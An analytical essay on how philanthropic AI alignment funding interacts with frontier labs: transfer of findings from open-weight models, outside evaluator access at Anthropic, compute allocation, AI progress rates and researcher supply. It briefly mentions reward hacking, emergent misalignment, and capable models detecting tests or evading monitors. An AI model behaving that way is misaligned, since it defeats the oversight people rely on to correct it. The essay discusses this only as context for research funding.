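There is little direct evidence on how often findings from open-weight models carry over to frontier ones. RLHF is an encouraging precedent, since researchers first made it work on much smaller systems than those labs now train with it. But it is only one success, and people are more likely to remember methods that scaled up than those that didn't.

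Researchers discovered that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and it is still uncertain how widely it holds. Thinking Machines Lab wants its grant recipients to study how effects like this change with a model's size, and which are quirks of a particular experiment. It asks similar questions about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

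A finding from an open model might not carry over to a frontier model, because a more capable model can detect that it is being tested or get past a monitor that easily catches a weaker model. Labs also keep many training details secret, so outsiders can't tell how closely an open model resembles a frontier one. Still, the best open-weight models are only some months behind the best publicly available models and work in broadly similar ways. A result from a recent open model is probably a reasonable guide to last year's frontier models, but less reliable for those now in training.

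Testing several sizes of model gives better evidence than testing one. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions by a small model, 90% by a model ten times larger, and 80% by a model 100 times larger. Somebody who tested only the small model would think the monitor worked well. The trend across all three suggests that it could do much worse on a frontier model.

Finding failures in open models can also be useful. If a researcher can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model by retraining it, other developers who use the same safeguards have a reason to check theirs. Some safety research is about open-weight models themselves, such as work on safeguards that survive retraining. Those results can be valuable even if they don't carry over to closed models, but a lab that never releases its weights has less reason to build on them.

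The best test of an outsider's finding is for a lab to repeat the experiment on its own models. This would be a clear case of crowding in, like a drug company paying for trials of a treatment based on public research. However, a drug company has to show regulators its trial results if it wants approval, while a lab that finds an outsider's method doesn't work doesn't have to tell anyone. The researcher then doesn't learn what went wrong, and a funder may pay somebody else to develop the same method.

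### Who decides what outsiders can study

Alignment researchers often most want to study an AI lab's own product, and the lab decides who may examine it and what they may publish. A drug company can likewise keep an unreleased drug to itself, but it can't stop academics from studying the disease.

Labs also have stronger models they haven't released. Gan notes that Anthropic has told investors it sometimes delays releases, or limits who can use a new model at first, so that its safety measures can keep up. This may be the responsible choice, but it also means most outsiders can't study a model during the months when the lab is deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

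Labs' control over access to their compute and models could make crowding in look stronger than it is. A lab will prefer outsiders whose research it expects to use, and it may turn away those whose findings could embarrass it or delay a product. A study of how often labs adopt outside results would then find a high rate, partly because the labs had chosen the researchers. Funders who care most about the unwelcome findings would get less for their money.

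A few outsiders have had much deeper access in 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some information could help malicious people and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members also received company equipment and a place to work. They can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

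METR used its access to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

Under the terms of the access, Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its risk analysis, but it can remove information that isn't public. METR can disclose that Anthropic made such cuts and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers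 move faster. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR's conclusions are public, but only people inside Anthropic can use most of the evidence behind them, so other labs learn less from METR's work than they would from a normal scientific paper. Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is fair, since it might help rivals with capability research, but withholding it still reduces the benefit to alignment research elsewhere.

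Outside funding for this kind of evaluation doesn't simply replace lab money. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially. A lab that wants a credible outside assessment therefore needs somebody else to pay the evaluators' salaries, though it might still respond by doing less testing of its own.

Free tokens are a small form of crowding in, because the lab adds its own resources to work that donors fund. METR says OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also provided it with access and tokens. Tokens probably cost a lab much less to supply than it charges customers, so valuing them at list price would overstate the contribution.

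METR has also tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to watch their own AI agents. An outsider can't test internal systems like these through a paid interface or on an open-weight model, so a grant can't pay for this work unless the labs cooperate.

Access for a few trusted organisations doesn't solve the problem for everyone else. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, stressed the importance of expert evaluators and repeatable tests. When only one team can see the evidence, other researchers can't check its work for mistakes.

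### Public computers, free credits and larger grants

Governments can give academics computing time directly. A pilot version of America's National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Allen and Taufer report that in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million to set up a centre to run a permanent version. By comparison, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $137 million a day.

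Public computing tends to help researchers who already have the most resources. Between 2014 and 2023, people at America's leading research universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer suggest that smaller institutions often lack the staff to apply for grants and manage them. NAIRR also supports AI research in general, so alignment researchers have to compete with other AI researchers for access. It is most useful for work on open-weight models, since a public computer can't run a model whose weights the lab won't share.

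Companies can offer credits for their own services, as Thinking Machines Lab does. These credits suit experiments that need retraining, such as checking whether a model has lost a dangerous ability or only learned to hide it. A researcher can try to bring the ability back with a little extra training, which is impossible through an interface that only lets users query the model. The credits are less flexible than cash because the researcher can spend them only on the company's service and may still need a grant to pay for staff.

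Credits and free accounts don't always lead to research. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that offered academics AI models or computing in September 2026, six of them from frontier labs. Five of the ten were open only to certain types of institution. Six didn't state how long access would last, and seven gave no figures on use or results. Some, such as Anthropic's plan for scientific teams, offer AI mainly as a tool for other research.

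Lavinda also describes a delay at an American university, where a team Lavinda led had won a 25-seat account. University policy required a review even of free AI tools, and 18 days after asking for approval, Lavinda had received only an automatic ticket. One case can't show how common such delays are, but anyone who counts credits as private money that a grant has drawn in should first check that somebody used them.

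Coefficient Giving has tried a much more expensive remedy, a $160 million grant to the nonprofit Resolution. Resolution announced the grant in July 2026, the month after it started, as Pirate Wires (2026) reported. Resolution says $108 million is a base grant, which includes a small budget for funding other researchers. The remaining $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much compute it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation.

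Resolution wants to put rigorous alignment research on a more equal footing with the frontier labs. It will buy tokens for AI help with mathematical reasoning, and GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments, but it plans no large training runs. This is a sensible use of outside money because it focuses on work that doesn't need a frontier lab's resources. The $160 million is nearly three-quarters of what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025, though Resolution may spend it over several years.

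In its launch announcement, Resolution argued that the labs' experiments are unlikely to give strong reasons for confidence before somebody trains a superhuman AI. It hopes that a mixture of theory and experiments will do better, but acknowledges that all its projects could fail. If Resolution is right about the labs, its grant pays for research they would not have done, so crowding out is unlikely. Crowding in is also unlikely at first, because a lab will probably not spend more on a theory until it can see how to use it.

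Resolution needs tokens, and if it buys them from a frontier lab, part of an alignment grant becomes revenue that the lab can spend on anything, including capability research. The sums would be tiny for a company of that size. But as outside groups rely more on AI to do their research, funders may want to know how much of each grant ends up with the labs.

Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several funders once it has results. It mentions the OpenAI Foundation and the wealth created by Anthropic's stock market listing as possible sources of money for the field. Its next funders will probably be philanthropists too, so success could bring in much more money for alignment without drawing in any private R&D.

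### Where a lab could find more compute for safety

A lab could do much more for alignment by changing how it uses its own computers. One percent of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure budget, at its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, would come to almost $400 million a year, nearly twice what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025.

Gan asks whether a lab should take compute from customers or from capability research if a regulator wanted it to use more for safety. In the model, safety research starts with 5% of the lab's compute, a figure Gan assumed rather than measured.

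The closest real figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The 6% excludes compute used by customers, so safety's share of the company's total compute would be smaller. Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share doesn't measure its whole safety effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to have outside evaluators monitor figures like these. Regular, verified figures would make it much easier to see how a lab responds to outside funding.

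In Gan's model, safety researchers get the same amount of extra compute whether it is taken from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers means they get less service, but it doesn't delay more capable models. Those models arrive later if the compute comes from capability research, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one. But people also live longer with the risks of existing models, and customers wait longer for better products.

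Whether the extra safety compute should come from customers or capability research depends on what happens when capability research is finished, which takes 18 months in Gan's scenario. Finishing it frees half of the lab's compute. If customers can use all of that compute straight away, a delay hurts them a lot, so the safety compute should come from customers. If they can't, a delay hurts them less, and some of the safety compute should come from capability research too. Under Gan's main assumptions, capability research is the better source if customers would end up with less than 63.5% of the lab's compute.

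In the model, raising the safety share from 5% to about 15% at customers' expense reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety research early reduces it to 51%. Gan took the initial 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate. If the initial risk is 25%, early safety research reduces it to 14%. The dividing line is 63.5% for both initial risks.

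The answer depends more on how much compute already goes to capability research. If that share is above 64%, slowing capability research is the cheaper option no matter how much compute customers could use. Anthropic's accounts show that at most 27% of its compute spending went on paying customers in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73% for everything else. Gan concludes that a lab in this position should take extra safety compute from capability research. This is plausible, but the 73% also covers free users, internal use and safety research, so the share for capability research alone could be below 64%. Gan's model also leaves out how rivals would respond if a lab slowed down.

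Gan doesn't consider outside researchers, but a lab that lent them compute would have to take it from its other work. In the model, moving one percentage point of compute out of capability research delays the end of the 18 months by about three days. At a lab of Anthropic's size, one percentage point is more compute than all the philanthropic AI safety funding of 2025 could have bought. A lab in a close race may not want to accept even a three-day delay, and a grant gives it little reason to. A regulator could require labs to share the compute, or labs could agree among themselves to share it.

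## Does AI move too fast for outside research to matter?

Even outsiders with enough compute and the right models need time to get a grant, do the research and get a company to adopt the result. In biomedicine this often takes more than ten years. An alignment result that took that long would probably be about models no longer in use.

### From application to private use

The NIH usually takes most of a year to put an application through its two rounds of review. The Department of Energy usually makes its small Phase 1 grants within about half a year.

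Most alignment funders promise faster decisions. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within three months on training programmes and similar projects, and within six weeks on grants for people changing careers. It finds most of its grants through its own research, so these times may not be typical of its larger grants, although Resolution's $160 million also took six weeks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is slower. Its 2026 rounds closed between April and July, with recommendations due between September and November, but it also makes faster grants of up to about $400,000. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, set a deadline of 23 August and promised recommendations two months later. Manifund, an online grants platform, can decide in days. Astralis Foundation promises applicants to *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, its call for AI policy projects, a first reply within four weeks and a final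 decision within eight.

Most of these are targets, and the money arrives some time after the decision. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to individuals, has warned of delays while it looks for new leaders.

| | NIH grant | Energy Phase 1 grant | Alignment grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Application to decision** | Most of a year | About half a year | Days to several months |
| **Money to result** | Often several years | About nine months | Months for many experiments, often years for theory |
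| **Result to private use** | Often over ten years after the grant | Often within a year of the grant, if investment counts as use | Possibly weeks, but nobody has measured it |

The NIH figures somewhat overstate how long companies take to respond. Azoulay and colleagues linked grants to patents, and a company may work with a scientific result for years before it has anything to patent. The energy grants show that private money can follow public money quickly when investors are only waiting for a test result. But those investors were buying shares in a startup, which takes less time than putting its technology to use.

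### How fast AI is changing

METR tracks AI progress with the time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person would need to do it. METR expects an AI agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours to succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours.

To estimate this, METR pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and gives the same tasks to the agent. It then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people took, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

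METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job, because the test tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, and the people timed on them know as little about the background as a new employee would.

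Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that doubling rate, horizons grow about tenfold each year (2^(12/3.6)) and would have grown by about 60% during the eleven weeks that METR spent inside Anthropic.

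The estimated doubling time has fallen partly because of faster progress and partly because METR changed its test. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that the estimate dropped from 165 days to 131 in January 2026, when METR added tasks and changed its testing software. The same models appeared to improve faster on the changed test. Some of the later fall to about 110 days may have a similar cause.

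Estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already seemed far too cautious by March. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five for a model released two and a half months earlier, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although METR was using harder tasks by then.

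*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. The trend also doesn't show whether each doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

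Ordinary research may be changing more slowly than the test scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. This slower growth matters more here than the gap in the figures, because how quickly a result becomes outdated depends on the rate of change.

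In its assessment of Anthropic, METR used a broader measure than time horizons and estimated that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up in the next year. It acknowledges that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations.

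The evidence for a doubling time of a few months is good for coding tasks but weaker for research as a whole. Even by the more cautious estimates, AI changes a great deal in the time an NIH grant takes to produce a patent.

### What a delay costs

A simple model shows how much the delay could matter. If a result loses half its value every h years, the share left after a delay of t years is

(1/2)^(t/h)

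If h is one year, a result that takes six years to reach a lab keeps less than 2% of its value. A one-year delay leaves 50%, and a three-month delay leaves 84%. The one-year half-life is an assumption, and the answer changes a lot with other values:

| Delay | Half-life of 3 months | Half-life of 1 year | Half-life of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 84% | 97% |
| 1 year | 6% | 50% | 87% |
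| 6 years | Almost nothing | 1.6% | 44% |

Results might become outdated in proportion to AI progress rather than calendar time. If so, doubling the speed of progress would cut a one-year half-life to six months, and a one-year delay would leave results with only 25% of their value.

The model can also be used to estimate the value of quicker grant decisions. Suppose a funder decides in two weeks instead of three months and chooses equally good projects. With a one-year half-life, each result is worth about 16% more when it reaches a lab. The gain is 80% with a three-month half-life, but only 3% with a five-year one. A funder of long-lasting research therefore has little reason to rush, especially if more careful review would lead to better choices.

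All these figures assume that the lab would never have found the result itself. Suppose the half-life is one year and the outside result arrives after a year, but the lab would have found it alone after 18 months. The grant adds only the difference between 50% and 35%, or about 15% of the original value. Faster labs therefore reduce the value of outside research in two ways, by making its results outdated sooner and by shortening its lead over the labs' own work.

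### Which results last

Tests of particular models go out of date fastest. For example, METR released an expanded set of tasks in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the set "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could do almost all the tasks, so their scores no longer separated them. In May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and by November it had moved to harder tasks.

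Replacing a test is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of designing them.

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. A researcher who first has to wait three months for a grant may finish after the lab has released a newer model, so a funder who wants timely tests has to support a permanent team in advance. The test results will still become outdated, but the team can use its skills and software on the next model.

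General methods last longer. Christiano and others were working on RLHF in 2017, and labs still use it on models far more capable than any that existed then. Theory can last too. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge, which might let the judge supervise work too hard to check directly. Their mathematical argument didn't depend on a particular model, and theorists were still developing it in 2025.

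Training data is probably somewhere in between. In 2022 Anthropic published a large collection of people's judgements about which chatbot answers were more helpful or less harmful, and outside researchers have since used it in experiments. People's views on what counts as harmful change slowly, but comparisons between two weak answers become less useful once models rarely give answers that bad.

Biomedicine shows a similar pattern. Li and colleagues found that research without patients seemed to keep contributing to new drug patents after the contribution of patient research had levelled off. The difference was modest, and drug research may be a poor guide to software research.

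A theorem can remain true but be of little use because its assumptions don't fit the systems that labs build. A monitoring method can stop working once models learn to evade it. Labs have little commercial reason to pay for theory, so a funder who chooses projects with lasting results may see little private money follow.

### Why labs could respond faster than drug companies

Speed can also help outside research. A drug company that learns of a promising discovery faces years of clinical trials, and an energy company may have to build a factory. An AI lab can read a paper, repeat the experiment on a small model and add the method to its next round of training. For a simple method, this could take weeks. A lab can add monitoring software without waiting for a new model.

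Frequent releases also help outside research get used. If a lab releases a new model every two or three months, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, a method that isn't ready for one model may be ready for the next.

Private companies could therefore respond to a successful alignment grant much sooner than to an NIH grant. Their response would also be easier to detect, because a few years might be enough to see whether labs had taken up an alignment method, whereas economists had to follow NIH grants for decades.

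But labs do not always use a good method as soon as they can. RLHF took about five years to reach ChatGPT, even though it needed no regulatory approval or new factory. A lab is likely to move faster when a method solves a problem its customers already complain about.

### Does automated research help small teams catch up?

AI can now do much of the work in a research project, which could especially help outsiders because they have so few staff. A nonprofit with five researchers can give a public model a programming task that would take one of them several days. As a small example, AI wrote practically all the code for ErnestScribbler's check of METR's data and helped with ideas for the analysis. Work like this once needed a programmer with a lot of free time.

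Labs have the same advantage, though, usually with better models and more compute. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tried to work out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if the company's models are improving twice as fast. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment or see the secret evidence.

Better models come partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms also takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

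research output = √(labour × compute)

With the same compute, researchers would have to do four to nine times as much work to produce two to three times as much output. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12. Cotra stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how AI affects outside teams. Suppose AI lets a lab's researchers do ten times as much work, while compute for experiments stays the same. The lab's output rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If an outside team gets the same help, its output rises by the same factor, and the ratio of the lab's output to the team's doesn't change. If the outside team has weaker models that let its researchers do only four times as much work, its output doubles and that ratio grows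 by about 60%.

The outside team still produces twice as much as before, which is good for alignment even if the lab is further ahead. Theorists might gain more because they need few experiments, so their output could rise by nearly the full factor of four.

Labs probably get more help from AI than outsiders do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that labs have stronger models they haven't released and use AI with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. The 10,000 figure is a loose guess, and a well-funded nonprofit can afford far more compute than an ordinary user. Labs may also find better ways to use AI for research and keep them secret.

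How much the compute gap matters depends on whether extra labour can make up for limited experiments. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that the speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute would stop AI from accelerating research. If Davidson is right, outsiders should also get more out of the computers they have. But Davidson thinks a shortage could still slow research later, and teams with only a few GPUs would probably notice it before a lab did.

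AI also helps more with some parts of research than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and says the faster progress might not extend to other work.

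AI may speed up capability research more than the alignment research meant to keep up with it, because capability researchers can often tell from a test score whether an idea worked. Some alignment researchers can too, for example by counting how many planted acts of sabotage a monitor catches. But no simple score shows whether a model that behaves well in tests would behave well with real power.

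AI's uneven abilities may help outsiders more than labs, at least for now. If AI can write the code but can't reliably choose a good question, a small team with unusual ideas can contribute more than its budget suggests. That could change quickly, since METR's results also show models improving at tasks that are hard to score.

Automation could also change how labs respond to grants. A lab whose AI agents can reproduce a published experiment overnight will find outside research easier to adopt. The same agents will make it cheaper for the lab to do that research itself, so more outside projects will be ones the lab would soon have done anyway.

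## Do grants create more alignment researchers or bid up their pay?

AI agents can do some of a research team's work, but much of any research grant is still spent on people. Grants therefore add less research if the supply of researchers is inelastic, meaning that higher pay attracts few new ones.

Suppose there are 1,000 alignment researchers who each earn $200,000, with 800 at frontier labs and 200 at nonprofits. Donors then give the nonprofits another $50 million a year for salaries. The result depends on how many people enter the field and how the labs respond:

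| | Pay | At labs | At nonprofits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the grants** | $200,000 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| **Plenty of new people at current pay** | $200,000 | 800 | 450 | 1,250 |
| **Numbers grow in step with pay, lab budgets fixed** | $224,000 | 716 | 402 | 1,118 |
| **Nobody new, lab budgets fixed** | $250,000 | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |
| **Nobody new, labs pay to keep all their staff** | $450,000 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

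If nobody new enters the field and the labs pay whatever it takes to keep their staff, their salary bill rises from $160 million to $360 million. A study of lab spending would find that each grant dollar had drawn in four private dollars, even though nobody did any more research.

### What public money did to scientists' pay

Most R&D spending goes to salaries. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used a national survey to see what happened to US scientists' pay when the government spent more on R&D. Pay rose significantly, particularly for people in defence-related fields, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers.

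Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high, because some of the extra spending just raises scientists' pay. This also makes scientists more expensive for companies that receive no public money, so those companies do less research.

Studies of individual companies can easily miss the effect of public funding on scientists' pay, as Van Reenen (2022) explains in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*. They usually compare companies that got public money with companies that didn't in the same year. If the funding raises scientists' pay everywhere, both groups pay more and the comparison doesn't show the increase. The NIH and energy studies have the same limitation, although a single windfall or a $150,000 grant is too small to change scientists' pay nationally.

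Later work suggests that higher pay absorbs some of the money but not most of it. *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* found that, in a group of OECD countries, raising the rate of direct subsidy by one percentage point increased research jobs in companies by at least 1% in the long run. Spending rose 20% to 30% more than employment did, so about four-fifths of the increase reflected extra staff. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2012) found that R&D wages in the Netherlands rose by about 2% when tax relief covered a 10% larger fraction of them. The 2019 draft of the defence study by Moretti and colleagues also concluded that companies had employed more researchers, not merely paid them more.

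Goolsbee's warning is therefore most relevant in the short run. Van Reenen thinks the supply of researchers can grow, especially through immigration, but perhaps not quickly. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, criticised American policy for subsidising companies' demand for scientists without ensuring that the number of scientists would grow. Training more people avoids much of the problem, since it adds researchers and makes each one cheaper to hire. Van Reenen cites a study which found that three new technical universities in Finland led to about 20% more US patents by Finnish inventors.

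### Papers, graduates and university patents

Public research money pays for scientific papers, training, and inventions that universities patent. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) estimates how each affects established companies, using data on about 3,400 publicly traded American companies from 1980 to 2015.

Arora and colleagues used the party balance of the congressional subcommittees that draft agencies' budgets to find changes in public funding unrelated to new technology. Budgets tend to be larger when a subcommittee has more Democrats, and when the majority party has a narrower margin. They then worked out how much each company depended on science that each agency funds. They identified the graduates who would be useful to a company by using software to compare the text of PhD dissertations with that of the company's patents.

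| Change at the company | With more relevant university patents | With more relevant PhD graduates |
|---|---|---|
| **Patents** | −51% | +53% |
| **Scientific papers** | −33% | +22% |
| **Prominent scientists employed** | −8% | +9% |
| **R&D spending** | −38% (weak evidence) | +33% |

More university papers, by themselves, had little or no effect.

The percentages in the table are for an increase of one standard deviation, which would nearly triple the average company's stock of relevant university patents and multiply its pool of relevant graduates by about 2.5. They are also extrapolated in a straight line from the average company. The curve that Arora and colleagues fitted implies about 25% fewer company patents, rather than 51%, for the increase in university patents, and 38% more, rather than 53%, for the increase in graduates. On that curve, a 10% increase in university patents implies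 about 2.5% fewer company patents, and a 10% increase in graduates implies about 3.4% more.

Arora and colleagues suspect that university patents hurt established companies because startups turn them into competing products. Companies' market value fell as relevant university patents increased, which fits this explanation. New graduates help companies by making it cheaper for them to do their own research.

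This makes the NIH patent studies less encouraging. They show that companies cite public science and that more NIH money leads to more company patents. If papers alone do little, some of that gain may come from hiring the people who wrote them rather than from reading their work. The studies may also miss losses at some companies. Azoulay and colleagues counted patents from companies of all sizes, so biotech startups could have gained more than established drug companies lost.

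Arora and colleagues warn against generalising from the life sciences, where they found that public science helped company research more than in other industries. But their separate estimates for each industry show this difference mainly in the papers companies publish. University patents reduced company patenting about as much in the life sciences as in computing.

The journal version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, concludes more cautiously that papers have little immediate direct effect on average, which is compatible with the long delays in the NIH data. It also finds that papers help more at companies near the technological frontier.

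The result for frontier companies is encouraging for alignment funders. In the 2023 version, companies in the top tenth for novel patents barely reduced their patenting when university patents increased, and they gained more from new graduates than other companies did. AI labs seem likely to behave like this group, although the data end in 2015 and the labs patent little of their alignment work.

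How the result for papers applies to alignment is less clear. An alignment paper often comes with working code, which makes it more like an invention than abstract science. Labs can use such work quickly, but it may also replace work they would have done themselves. The case for training is stronger, because graduates increased company research in every industry Arora and colleagues examined.

### How fast can the field train people?

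A PhD takes about five years, but many people who move into alignment already know how to program or do research. MATS, the best-known training programme in AI safety, gives them 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research with an experienced mentor.

MATS is a product of grants. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, quotes Alexander Berger as saying that Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to MATS in 2019, when it was a student side project. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes about 100 people at a time, and in 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year. It has trained more than 500 researchers, a large number given that perhaps a few thousand people work on AI risk in any capacity.

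There is no shortage of applicants. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) reports that selective full-time programmes accept about 3% to 10% of applicants. Anthropic's fellowship accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000, or roughly 32 people. These rates exaggerate how many researchers more money could produce, because many people apply to several programmes and some of those rejected may not be suited to research. Still, the rates suggest that the field is limited partly by the number of places.

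Adding places requires more mentors, who are harder to find than applicants. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that a typical cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Many of the mentors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the labs already contribute staff time to a programme that philanthropists pay for. Mentoring also gives the labs plenty of time to assess possible recruits.

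### The pay gap

MATS fellows receive $1,250 a week, equivalent to $65,000 a year. More experienced researchers can apply for a MATS residency, which lasts 6 to 24 months and pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year. Senior researchers at frontier labs can earn $500,000 to $1 million.

With $75 million a year for salaries, a funder could hire 100 people at $750,000 each, or about 340 at $220,000, the middle of the MATS residency range. Matching the labs' pay is worth it only for someone with very rare skills, and a lab can raise its offer to keep that person. Money may matter less to some lab employees now that Anthropic's shares have made them rich. They could afford a large pay cut, or to stop working.

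Funders recruit from companies. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide, describes a grantmaker who travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run a safety organisation. Coefficient Giving also gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major lab and had other offers. Hiring someone away from capability research adds to alignment research, but if they were already doing alignment at a lab that can't replace them, the move may add nothing. They might still have more freedom outside the lab.

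### When a lab hires a graduate

MATS reports that 80% of people who finished its program before 2025 now work in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded a safety startup. The 80% includes people at labs, nonprofits and government institutes, so it doesn't show how many went to each. Berger says MATS graduates make up "a meaningful portion of safety staff" at some of the biggest companies.

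Surveys of graduates probably make the results look better than they are. *Where do MATS alumni go?* uses a 2025 survey with 123 responses and warns that successful graduates were more likely to answer. In an earlier MATS survey, only three graduates of the full programme said they were working on AI capabilities. Two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and one of those two described the job as both alignment and pretraining. A lab can also move people from alignment to capability research after hiring them.

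Suppose donors pay to train 100 people and the labs hire 40 of them. If the labs had alignment projects they couldn't staff, the training crowds in private spending. Forty new researchers at $500,000 each would add $20 million a year to lab spending. A summer 2026 place at MATS came with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute, so 40 places would cost about $1.1 million, plus housing, travel and staff. Few grants would have a higher ratio of private to public money.

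But the labs may have planned to fill 40 alignment jobs anyway. If so, without the programme they would have hired other people or trained beginners themselves, and spent about the same amount. The donors' money would have covered part of the labs' recruitment and training costs. Anthropic runs its own fellowship, so at least one lab is willing to pay for this kind of training.

Anthropic's fellowship turns away 98% of applicants, which also counts against the idea that labs can't find people. Anthropic is not short of beginners, but it may still be short of people who have completed a research project, such as MATS graduates. Labs also have a reason to train too few people, since a rival can hire trainees as soon as they become useful. Donors, by contrast, benefit whichever employer a graduate chooses, as long as the graduate keeps working on alignment.

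Whether a fellowship adds a researcher to the field probably depends on who receives it. A machine learning PhD who already had a lab offer gains little from a fellowship, and the lab would have hired them anyway. A software engineer who would otherwise have stayed in advertising does add to the field, even if a lab pays their salary afterwards. A programme that selects the strongest applicants will tend to get more people with good alternatives, so its placement record may partly reflect people who needed little help.

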